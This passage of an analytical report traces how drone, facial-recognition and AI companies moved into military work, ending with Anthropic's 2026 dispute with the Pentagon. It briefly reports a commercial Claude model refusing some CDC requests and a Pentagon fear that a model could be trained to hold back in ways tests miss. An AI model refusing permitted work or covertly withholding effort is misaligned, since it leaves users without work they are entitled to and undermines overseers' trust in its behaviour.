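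US restrictions on Chinese drones protected Skydio in the government market but not in the consumer one. At the end of 2019 Congress barred the Pentagon from buying drones made in China, mainly for fear that they could send data to the Chinese government. Some states later restricted their own agencies. The Pentagon also kept a list of small drones that it had checked for security, and Skydio was among the first companies on it. Consumers could still buy drones at the time from DJI, the Chinese company that was Skydio's strongest competitor. Skydio therefore had to compete with DJI in the market where profits were thinnest, but not for some of the most valuable customers.

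By August 2023, Skydio said it already supplied every branch of the US armed forces, more than half of the state transport departments and over 200 public safety agencies (McNabb, 2023, *Skydio Shifts Focus*). It had raised $230 million that February, bringing its total funding to $562 million, and had opened a larger factory.

Investors who had just put in that much money would have expected rapid growth, and government and business sales offered a better chance of it. They may have pushed for the change, but Bry wrote that he had made the "very difficult decision" himself. He did not describe any discussion with staff or investors, so we can't tell from his account whether anyone at Skydio objected. An engineer who had joined to film mountain bikers could reasonably have felt misled by the company's denial in 2020, though Bry may have meant it at the time.

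Skydio's change was a pivot in the strict sense, because the company gave up one group of customers altogether. But it did not become dependent on a single contract, because armed forces, police departments, electricity companies and transport departments were all buying its drones, and it could have survived losing any one of them.

### Clearview AI removes its founder

Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from websites and social media without asking the people in them, and sold police forces a tool that matches a face against the collection. It never had much of a consumer business. The dispute at the company arose as new leaders tried to win more work from the federal government.

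Hoan Ton-That, a founder of Clearview AI, resigned as chief executive in December 2024. He became president and kept his board seat, then took a job as chief technology officer of Architect Capital, a lender to technology companies. A few weeks later, in April 2025, Clearview's shareholders voted him off the board. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI removes founder from board*, which relies on reporting by Forbes, says he had not expected the removal.

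Hal Lambert, an investor who had become one of Clearview's two chief executives, told Forbes that the company was going "in a different direction". It was seeking contracts with the Trump administration, and Lambert said it had talked to the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies.

Nothing either man is reported to have said supports the idea that Ton-That lost his company because he opposed government work, although the sequence of events makes it look that way. He had built Clearview around sales to law enforcement, so he is unlikely to have objected to government customers in principle. Unlike Kairos's founder, he did not allege that anyone removed him over a choice of customer. Lambert's phrase could refer to the pursuit of federal contracts, to Clearview's management or to its finances.

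Money may have been part of the reason for the vote. Ton-That had talked to Architect about a loan to Clearview the year before, and Biometric Update reports that the company was now considering selling shares instead. A director who worked for a possible lender would have had a conflict of interest in that decision. Shareholders might also have wanted someone with better connections in Washington. Whatever their reasons, too few shareholders still supported Ton-That for him to keep his seat.

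### Axon's ethics advisers resign

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, kept its customers but changed its product. It says that more than 95 per cent of state and local police forces in the United States use at least one of its products. From 2018 it consulted an AI ethics board of outside experts, which grew to twelve academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. Axon followed the board's early advice not to put facial recognition on its body cameras, because the board doubted that anyone could use it responsibly.

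Axon's AI ethics board spent more than a year considering a proposal to put Tasers on drones. The company wanted to begin with a small trial by police, and in May 2022 a majority of the board advised against the trial. On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Less than ten days later Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, announced that the company was developing Taser drones that schools could install to stop such attacks, a use the board had never considered.

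Barry Friedman, the board's chair, said he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the members, as the board's operating principles required. Nine of the twelve members resigned within a week. They wrote in a joint letter that they had always known their role was advisory and had accepted it when Axon rejected their advice in the past, but had now "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* gives the fullest account of the dispute.

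Smith's best argument was that police officers already shoot people, and a stun gun on a drone might let them stop an attacker without killing anyone or entering the room. Axon estimated that officers could have used an armed drone instead of lethal force in 57 per cent of fatal police shootings, but did not share the analysis behind the figure when The Markup asked. The former advisers feared that remote weapons would make officers more willing to use force, and that the surveillance needed to trigger them would affect black pupils most, because they are more likely to attend closely watched schools.

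Unlike a company's directors, an ethics board like Axon's cannot veto a product, delay an announcement or dismiss the chief executive. Axon's operating principles required the company to consult the board, but when Smith went ahead anyway, the board had no practical way to enforce the rule. It also did not control the record of its work. By September 2023, Axon's website no longer carried the board's reports, and the board's old web address led to a letter from Smith.

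Their resignations led Axon to pause its Taser drone project temporarily, which their advice had not done. In April 2023 the company again described drones with "less-lethal" weapons as a long-term aim, and that July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones for police and military units. It had still not shipped a Taser drone to any customer.

The departures also removed the advisers most willing to oppose the company, as Hirschman's account of exit would predict. In September 2022 Axon set up a new advisory council, led by one of its own executive vice-presidents, to consider "a limited number of products per year". A charitable foundation that owned shares proposed that Axon drop the drones, and complained that Smith had not promised to heed the new council either. Ryan Calo, a law professor who had served on the old board, concluded that ethics was good but that "law needs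 to be a backstop".

### Small military AI companies in 2026

After the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its work in March 2026, investors also became interested in small firms, often founded by veterans, that build AI specifically for armed forces. Smack Technologies, a 19-person start-up near Los Angeles, and EdgeRunner AI told Reuters that they had begun to get calls from generals and from investors who had previously shown no interest (*Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, April 2026).

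Smack's experience illustrates the valley of death. It won a Marine Corps contract in March 2025 and by October had delivered a prototype that cut a planning process from months to about 15 minutes. The Marines considered it a success but had not budgeted for full production until fiscal year 2027, and the project stalled. Within weeks of the dispute with Anthropic becoming public, the Marines invited Smack to meetings about starting production in 2026.

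In the same period, the government signed a Space Force contract that EdgeRunner had waited more than a year for. Tyler Saltsman, its chief executive, said he could not prove that the dispute had hastened the decision but had "a sneaky suspicion it did". The Pentagon was already trying to buy faster, so some of these contracts might have come anyway. Both companies also benefit if investors believe that demand for their products has jumped. A Pentagon technologist supported part of their account, telling Reuters that the department had realised how heavily it relied on one AI supplier and needed others.

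These companies would have a case even if Anthropic had not been excluded. The leading models usually run in large data centres, and soldiers may lose their connection to them in battle. Andrew Markoff, a former Marine and co-founder of Smack, also argues that general models lack the right training, because "there is no training set for World War Three". They can't work out, for example, which munitions have to reach which place at what second. Smack trains its own models on military data and the knowledge of experienced officers.

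Smack announced $32 million in investment in early March, as the dispute was reaching its height. Funding rounds usually take weeks or months to arrange, so investors had probably decided to back the company before the Pentagon acted. In Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*, Sherman Williams, a Navy veteran whose firm AIN Ventures invests in defence start-ups, conceded that none of them would beat the largest laboratories on tests of reasoning. He argued that a model "85% as capable" that works on a poor battlefield network is more useful than GPT-5 in a data centre that soldiers can't reach. Many of the companies adapt free, openly available models, which costs far less than building one from scratch.

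A company like this has little reason to argue internally about serving the military, but it depends more on the Pentagon's decisions than Google or even Clarifai did. In April 2026 Smack had contracts with the Marine Corps, the Navy and the Air Force, which all belong to the same department. If that department slowed its purchases again, Smack would need its new investors to keep funding it until orders came.

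## How the leading laboratories came to accept military work, 2024 and 2025

Unlike Anduril and Smack Technologies, the leading AI laboratories had made their names with research and civilian products, and some had published rules against military work. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" applications, Meta barred military use of its Llama models, and Google still had its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons. By February 2025 all three companies had removed or relaxed those rules. That summer OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI each signed a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

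These companies each added a small military business to a far larger civilian one, so none of them pivoted in the strict sense. Some employees nevertheless thought their company was breaking a promise.

### OpenAI rewrites its usage policy

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policy prohibited activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then replaced the page without announcing the change. The new policy still barred customers from using its models to harm people or to "develop or use weapons", but it no longer mentioned the military. The Intercept reported the removal two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

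OpenAI initially said it wanted clear rules that were easy to remember. A spokesperson then told Army Technology and other outlets that the company was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it was unclear whether the old wording permitted this. A ban on all military use would cover even administrative work such as payroll, but OpenAI could have added an exception for cybersecurity instead of removing the general ban. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, told The Intercept that the new wording left room to support military operations as long as the work did not count as weapons development in a narrow sense.

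No staff protest over the new policy seems to have become public. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board. Nakasone, a retired general, had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command until that February. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI said his experience would help it defend its systems against sophisticated attackers. Critics outside the company, including the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, saw the appointment as a reason not to trust OpenAI with users' data. The appointment gave the board a member who knew the agencies OpenAI wanted as customers, though it did not commit the company to any military work.

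Lazzaro (2024) reported in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that OpenAI was seeking defence business more actively by October. Many senior people had left the company that year, but Lazzaro could not tell whether its military ambitions were a factor. Some of those who left cited safety, and most said only that they wanted new opportunities.

### The DeepMind letter

At Google, the dispute began before the company changed its rules, because some DeepMind employees believed its cloud division was already breaking them. Nearly 200 people, about 5 per cent of the laboratory's workforce, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024. TIME made the letter public that August in *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts*.

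The signatories wrote that their letter was not about any particular conflict, but they linked to a report that Google sold cloud and AI services directly to Israel's defence ministry under Project Nimbus, a wider contract with the Israeli government. They asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether armies and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud, cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and set up a body to prevent such use in future.

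DeepMind's leaders had less power than before to grant these requests. They had failed to win more autonomy from Google in 2021, and two years later Google merged the laboratory with its other AI team, Google Brain. Google's cloud division now sold DeepMind's technology as part of its own software. One employee told TIME that military contracts weren't "really our decision any more".

Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered the letter at a staff meeting in June. She said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service and usage policy legally bound its cloud customers. Google maintained that Nimbus was not directed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence. The letter had already argued that this statement did not deny that Google's technology enabled violence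 or surveillance. Several Google workers also said that the company, for privacy reasons, could see little of what government customers did on its servers, in which case it might be unable to enforce the policy Ibrahim cited.

Four people told TIME that by August Google had done none of the things the letter asked for. Roughly the same proportion of Alphabet's employees had signed the letter against Project Maven in 2018, but that campaign involved many more people and opposed a contract that was about to expire. Management had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 Google dismissed at least 28 employees after sit-ins at its offices against Nimbus.

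### Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI find defence partners

In a memorandum signed on 24 October 2024, President Joe Biden told national security agencies to make more use of the most advanced AI models. Three leading developers announced defence work within six weeks.

Meta went first, reversing its ban on military use on 4 November and opening Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors, as GZERO Media's *The AI military-industrial complex is here* recounts. Anyone can download Llama and run it on their own computers, so Meta never had a good way to enforce the ban. Days before the reversal, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a Llama model for military purposes. Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, built a version called Defense Llama. It could help plan operations and analyse an adversary's weaknesses, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*.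 Meta's staff do not appear to have protested publicly.

Three days later Anthropic announced an agreement with Palantir and Amazon to supply its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies. The agencies would use Claude inside Palantir's software, on Amazon's servers, to search large amounts of data, review documents and help officials make urgent decisions. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) notes that the Palantir system had Impact Level 6 accreditation, which the Pentagon requires for information classified as secret. Obtaining such approval can take a software company a long time, so Anthropic could reach classified users sooner through partners that already had it.

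Anthropic had prepared for the Palantir agreement in June 2024, when it announced exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies. The agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but not to design weapons, spread disinformation or carry out malicious cyber operations. No petition or resignation over the agreement seems to have become public. Anthropic's employees may have agreed with it or argued about it in private.

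OpenAI's staff objected when the company announced a partnership with Anduril on 4 December 2024. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone attacks and combine them with Anduril's hardware and software. The aim, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024), was to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time". The companies said AI would reduce the burden on crews defending bases, who may have very little time to decide whether an object on a screen is dangerous.

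Employees raised concerns on internal forums the same day. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarises messages that The Washington Post had seen. Some employees asked how OpenAI would stop anyone from using the system against aircraft with people on board. One complained that the company was playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer, and another worried about its reputation. Executives replied that the partnership covered only defensive systems. Other employees supported the deal.

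That answer described what OpenAI intended, but the employees had asked how it would enforce the limit. Software that can detect and track a drone needs only different training data to track a crewed aircraft, and Anduril also makes attack drones. Any lasting restriction would have to come from the contract, which the companies did not publish.

### Google drops its pledge and DeepMind staff turn to a union

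On 4 February 2025 Google removed the section of its AI Principles headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which had listed weapons and some kinds of surveillance. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) compared the page with earlier screenshots. In the revised principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer excluded any particular use.

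Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, explained the change in a blog post, writing that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security" (Fortune, 2025). In 2014, Hassabis had reportedly made Google promise never to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Parul Koul, president of the Alphabet Workers Union, criticised the company for dropping its commitment without consulting employees or the public.

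In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind staff in London, out of around 2,000 employees in Britain, were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. People involved cited the abandoned pledge and Google's work for Israel, and at least five employees had resigned over the same issues. Google said it encouraged open dialogue with its staff.

A union could protect objectors better than a petition, because it could pay for legal advice and organise a strike. But an employer in Britain that has to recognise a union only has to bargain with it over pay, hours and holidays, so DeepMind's staff would still have had to persuade Google to discuss its customers. The campaign continued into 2026, and by May, according to Fortune (2026), the union was representing DeepMind workers who wanted to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI.

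### Should a careful company supply the army?

Executives at all these companies argued in much the same way that authoritarian states will build military AI whatever American companies do, so democracies need the best models to deter attacks and protect their soldiers. OpenAI's leaders told staff this after the Anduril announcement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had gone further in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain military superiority and then share the technology's benefits widely.

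A second argument was that armies will buy AI from someone, so the choice of supplier matters. A developer that studies its models' failures can warn the buyer where not to trust them and write limits into a contract. If the most careful companies stay away, the Pentagon will rely on others that care less, much as it turned to Palantir after Google left Maven. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appealed to both arguments when he said that the company supported American-led efforts to make AI uphold "democratic values", in a statement quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI to develop US military tech under new deal*.

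Some OpenAI employees answered that the United States also arms authoritarian allies, so selling to a democracy does not ensure that only democracies benefit. Reis similarly complains that AI companies increasingly call their systems democratic without specifying what would make them so. The DeepMind signatories thought that any involvement with armies or weapons manufacturers would damage the laboratory's standing as a leader in responsible AI. That standing also makes a company's claim to be the careful supplier believable.

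The executives were probably right that one company's refusal would not keep AI out of the armed forces. Their argument about careful suppliers is weaker, because the Pentagon could buy from both careful and careless companies. In July 2025 it awarded xAI a contract less than a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts. A careful company could still improve the systems it supplied, if it kept its limits even when a competitor offered to work without them.

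### The agreements of summer 2025

Most military work with generative AI in late 2024 consisted of small projects and tests, according to Fortune (2024). The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office began a more ambitious effort the next summer, signing an agreement with OpenAI in June 2025 and nearly identical ones with Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July. According to the office's announcement, *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies to Address National Security* (2025), the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows". An ordinary chatbot might list the spare parts a unit needs, while an agent could also check the stock and place the order.

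The companies were to build prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", the latter meaning office work. OpenAI emphasised the office work in its announcement, mentioning healthcare for military families, purchasing data and cyber defence. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that the company's policies still prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons (*‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, 2025). OpenAI could keep that ban and still do a good deal of warfighting work, such as planning or intelligence analysis.

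The $200 million was a ceiling on each contract. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to each of that day's three recipients. The notice lists one of them as AIQ Phase LLC, evidently the company through which xAI received its award. The Pentagon had committed the same amount to OpenAI in June. The commitments to all four companies totalled just under $8 million, or about 1 per cent of the $800 million reported in headlines.

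The official notices gave July 2026 as the expected completion date, but Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years, and its entry in a procurement database, HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, runs to July 2027. OpenAI's entry, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, shows an extension from June 2026 to June 2027. It also shows that the award's potential value had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999, by 31 March 2026. Breaking Defense had expected OpenAI's deal to differ from large technology contracts that guarantee only a small part of the advertised sum, because the work was due within about a year, but on this record it did not. The entry would not include money that the Pentagon paid under other agreements.

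OpenAI said in June 2025 that its revenue was running at $10 billion a year. The full $200 million would have been 2 per cent of that if the Pentagon had spent it in one year, and the sum it actually committed was 0.02 per cent. Larger figures for military AI usually include other work. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counted $5.8 billion earmarked in one fiscal year for nine AI companies' work with the Pentagon. That total includes companies that only own large stakes in a recipient of one of the AI office's awards, so it is a poor measure of what the laboratories earned.

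### What the contract records reveal

The public learned much more on 8 September 2026 from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The news site had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages on the four agreements. The government had blacked out large parts of the pages.

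The companies had agreed to provide more than software. Each would brief officials on its models' performance and on how it expected the technology to develop, and comment on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four would take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. Google would also lead seminars on "responsible AI" and give briefings on how America's adversaries used the technology.

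The Pentagon could give the companies sensitive information in return, including test data, plans for adopting AI, and briefings on military missions and threats. It hoped this exchange would improve the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the records showed engineers working closely with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The published extracts show close collaboration, but the redactions make it hard to tell which of those systems the companies worked on.

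The agreements also required the companies to forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that this created a conflict of interest. A company might emphasise distant dangers that make its technology sound powerful and say less about present faults. The Pentagon reasoned that these companies understood the next generation of models better than anyone else. It could have accepted their forecasts and also paid independent researchers to check them.

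The Pentagon later expanded the prototype agreements, and in early 2026 it sought to put the models on classified networks, which led to its dispute with Anthropic over allowing all lawful uses. An amendment to OpenAI's contract dated 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work alongside government staff, including in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. The government redacted the entire text of the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The records released for Google and xAI contain no such section, though The Intercept was still waiting for their documents about classified networks. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment. OpenAI said its signed agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

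### "Minimal refusal rates"

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. These refusals matter more on a classified network, which the developer may be unable to monitor. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) revealed that one of the documents from the lawsuit called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates".

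OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed this wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that "this language does not appear in our executed contract". The Pentagon also says the document was a draft. There are some reasons to doubt that it was. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. The clause is in a version numbered P00003, and OpenAI and the government signed a separate paper on 6 February 2026 indicating that they had agreed to a version with that number. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed time to investigate.

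OpenAI's account could be true, since a draft and the final text may have had the same number. Only the full signed contract would show whether it is. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would seldom refuse. The Intercept disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright, which gives readers a reason for caution but does not affect the documents.

The Pentagon had a practical reason to want this, because an analyst studying an enemy's explosives needs answers that a developer would rightly withhold from the public. Anthropic had announced in June 2025 that its Claude Gov models, built for national security customers, "refuse less" when they handle classified material. It also told TIME in January 2026 that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily" be trained on Claude's constitution, in which it describes how it wants Claude to behave.

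In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) finds this exemption extraordinary because the constitution compares Claude to a soldier who may refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. He takes Anthropic to mean that the constitution does not govern its military models at all, a somewhat stronger claim than the company made. He also thinks legislatures and treaties should decide whether AI helps choose bombing targets, so that the answer does not depend on one chief executive's courage. A model could refuse less often on classified subjects and still keep firm limits on targeting or surveillance, but those limits would be much harder to reconcile with a general demand for as few refusals as possible.

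### Were investors behind the change?

There is no good evidence that investors pushed any of these companies into military work, though two investors stood to gain from it. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, was a major defence contractor and resold OpenAI's software. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, hosted Claude for the Palantir agreement and could earn money from the same customers. Neither investor is known to have demanded a change of policy.

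Pressure for immediate revenue is also an unlikely explanation, given the sums involved. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) noted that even the full $800 million was small beside the $40 billion OpenAI had raised from investors that March. Investors may have influenced the companies indirectly, because a company that has raised so much must keep finding new markets. A news report quoted in *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* attributed the rush for defence customers to "strategic and fiscal reasons".

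Access to later contracts was probably worth more to the companies than the first payment. All four deals were other transaction agreements, so a successful prototype could lead directly to a production contract. The companies could also learn what the armed forces needed and advise on AI strategy, which would help them sell later products and shape government policy.

Once OpenAI had dropped its ban on military work and Meta had opened Llama to military use, a rival that refused defence work risked leaving a trillion-dollar department to its competitors. The Pentagon added to this competitive pressure in June 2025, when only OpenAI had an award, by telling reporters that it would announce other partners within weeks. Many executives also seem to have sincerely believed that democracies needed their help. Only $2 million was committed to each agreement, so any of the four companies could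 have withdrawn in 2025 and lost almost no current revenue.

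## Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms and its divided investors, 2026

When Anthropic refused a Pentagon contract term in February 2026, the government tried to cut it off from other customers. President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. Some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to resolve the dispute, while others thought he was right to refuse.

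Anthropic earned about 80 per cent of its revenue from business customers, and its military work was a small addition. The dispute therefore did not amount to a move from consumer products to government contracts.

### Anthropic's military work before the dispute

Anthropic did not object to defence work as such. US intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025, and its counterintelligence agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret projects. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* reports that Anthropic was the first of the leading AI companies to work with classified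 information.

Anthropic also gave the Pentagon more freedom than it gave commercial customers. By January 2026 its usage policy for military users allowed some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these two prohibitions only through the contract, because it could not see what military users asked Claude and had no technical means of stopping them.

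### From the January memo to the designation

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two red lines.

Amodei negotiated with Emil Michael, a former technology executive who had become the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Their emails, from 4 December to 4 March, were mostly polite exchanges of arguments and draft wording. On 15 January Amodei wrote that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how the models behaved and where they failed, and that it was not "second-guessing" how the department conducted operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

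Two events in January made agreement harder. On 3 January US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later appeal ruling, mentions media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued the memo that required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, which made the negotiation with Anthropic a test of a general policy.

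Both sides began to argue in public. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for a "hard line" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, later described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government make companies supply what it considers essential to national defence. The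 two threats were hard to reconcile, since the department would be calling Claude too dangerous to use while also treating it as essential.

Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. He wrote that military decisions belonged to the department and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said that AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases, and that current models could not safely handle some uses. He concluded that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" grant the access the Pentagon wanted.

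At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted that a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" would never dictate how the military fought. He ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work the same day.

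Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received letters about it on 4 March. That morning Michael had sent Amodei revised contract wording and commented, "I think we are very close here". By 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### The Pentagon's case

An army has to know before an operation that its equipment will work. Suppose planners rely on Claude to sort intelligence for a raid, and a few hours beforehand someone at the supplier asks whether the raid complies with the terms of service. The question may be innocent, but a careful commander would start planning to do without the tool. Michael described the Maduro episode this way, writing that it had raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic might disable its software.

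Michael also said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon phone the company in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. His is the only account of this proposal in the court record, and he gave it after the lawsuit began. If it is accurate, it is one of the strongest points in the Pentagon's favour, because an officer facing an attack that will be over in minutes has no time to ask a company for permission to respond.

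Besides the contract, the Pentagon worried about the refusals trained into Claude. In 2025 the commercial version had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. But nobody can fully inspect what a large model has learned, so a supplier with strong moral views could, in theory, train the next version to hold back in ways that tests would miss.

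The all-lawful-uses term also had a democratic argument behind it, that elected officials and not a supplier should decide what the armed forces may do. Defence officials also told Albergotti that the exceptions were unnecessary because the uses Anthropic feared were already illegal (*Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, 2026).

Amodei replied that the law had not kept up with AI. An agency may lawfully hold millions of scattered records, too many for any team of analysts to combine, but a model might assemble them into a profile of each person in an afternoon. His argument about weapons was mostly that Claude made too many mistakes to choose and attack targets without human control.

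If both uses were already illegal, the Pentagon would have given up little by writing the prohibitions into the contract. The Pentagon could reply that a contractual ban would still give Anthropic a say in borderline cases. Courts or government lawyers normally decide whether an operation is lawful, but under such a ban Anthropic could claim a breach if it read "mass surveillance" more broadly than they did.

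The Pentagon's argument was a good reason to buy from another company, a switch Amodei had offered to make easier, but a much weaker reason to punish Anthropic's dealings with everyone else. Albergotti found that almost everyone he spoke to in Silicon Valley, including people who disagreed with Anthropic, thought a company should be able to set the terms of its government contracts without fear of punishment.

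### What Anthropic stood to lose

In early March, Anthropic's sales were running at about $19 billion a year, up from $14 billion a few weeks earlier, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. The table compares the sums in the dispute with the $19 billion figure.

| Sum | Amount | Share of $19 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Money the Pentagon committed in July 2025 | About $2 million | 0.01 per cent |
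| The contract ceiling, spread over the agreement's two years | $100 million a year | 0.5 per cent |
| The whole ceiling, if spent in one year | $200 million | 1.1 per cent |
| Anthropic's estimate of lost 2026 revenue, "multiple billions", taken as at least $2 billion | $2 billion or more | At least 10.5 per cent |
| All sales to businesses | About $15.2 billion | 80 per cent |

Anthropic could easily give up the contract. But many businesses that used Claude also worked for the Pentagon, and Hegseth told them in his post to choose between the two. Taken literally, the post barred even Amazon, a military supplier, from dealing with Anthropic. Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and hosted its models.

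Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon. The company had good reason to stress the damage, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner, which paid Anthropic several million dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for work it was doing for the Food and Drug Administration.

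Investors could lose much more than the missing revenue. Anthropic had recently raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, or 20 times its annual sales. If share buyers had kept to that ratio, losing $2 billion in annual sales would have cut the company's value by $40 billion, 200 times the contract ceiling. This estimate is rough, because frightened buyers might also have paid less for each dollar of sales. Anthropic was letting employees sell shares at the time, and investors expected it to list on the stock market before long. Both the employee share sale and the listing depended on steady growth in its business revenue.

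The government's lawyers later described the measures more narrowly than Hegseth had, telling the San Francisco court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Under that interpretation, most of Anthropic's business sales were safe. A cautious company might still have dropped Claude because it could not be sure that Hegseth agreed with the lawyers.

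It is hard to tell how much Anthropic lost. The government pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing, but a court had already suspended the broadest measures by then, so the growth is weak evidence of what those measures would have done. In September, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which could be true even if its revenue was growing quickly.

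### What the investors wanted

Anthropic's large investors mostly worked in private to calm the dispute. Reuters, citing seven people, reported on 4 March that investors had assured Anthropic's executives of their support and urged them to find a solution with the Pentagon. Amodei had discussed the matter with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq were talking to Anthropic and other investors, and some investors were contacting people they knew in the Trump administration. They focused on preventing a ban that would apply to every Pentagon contractor.

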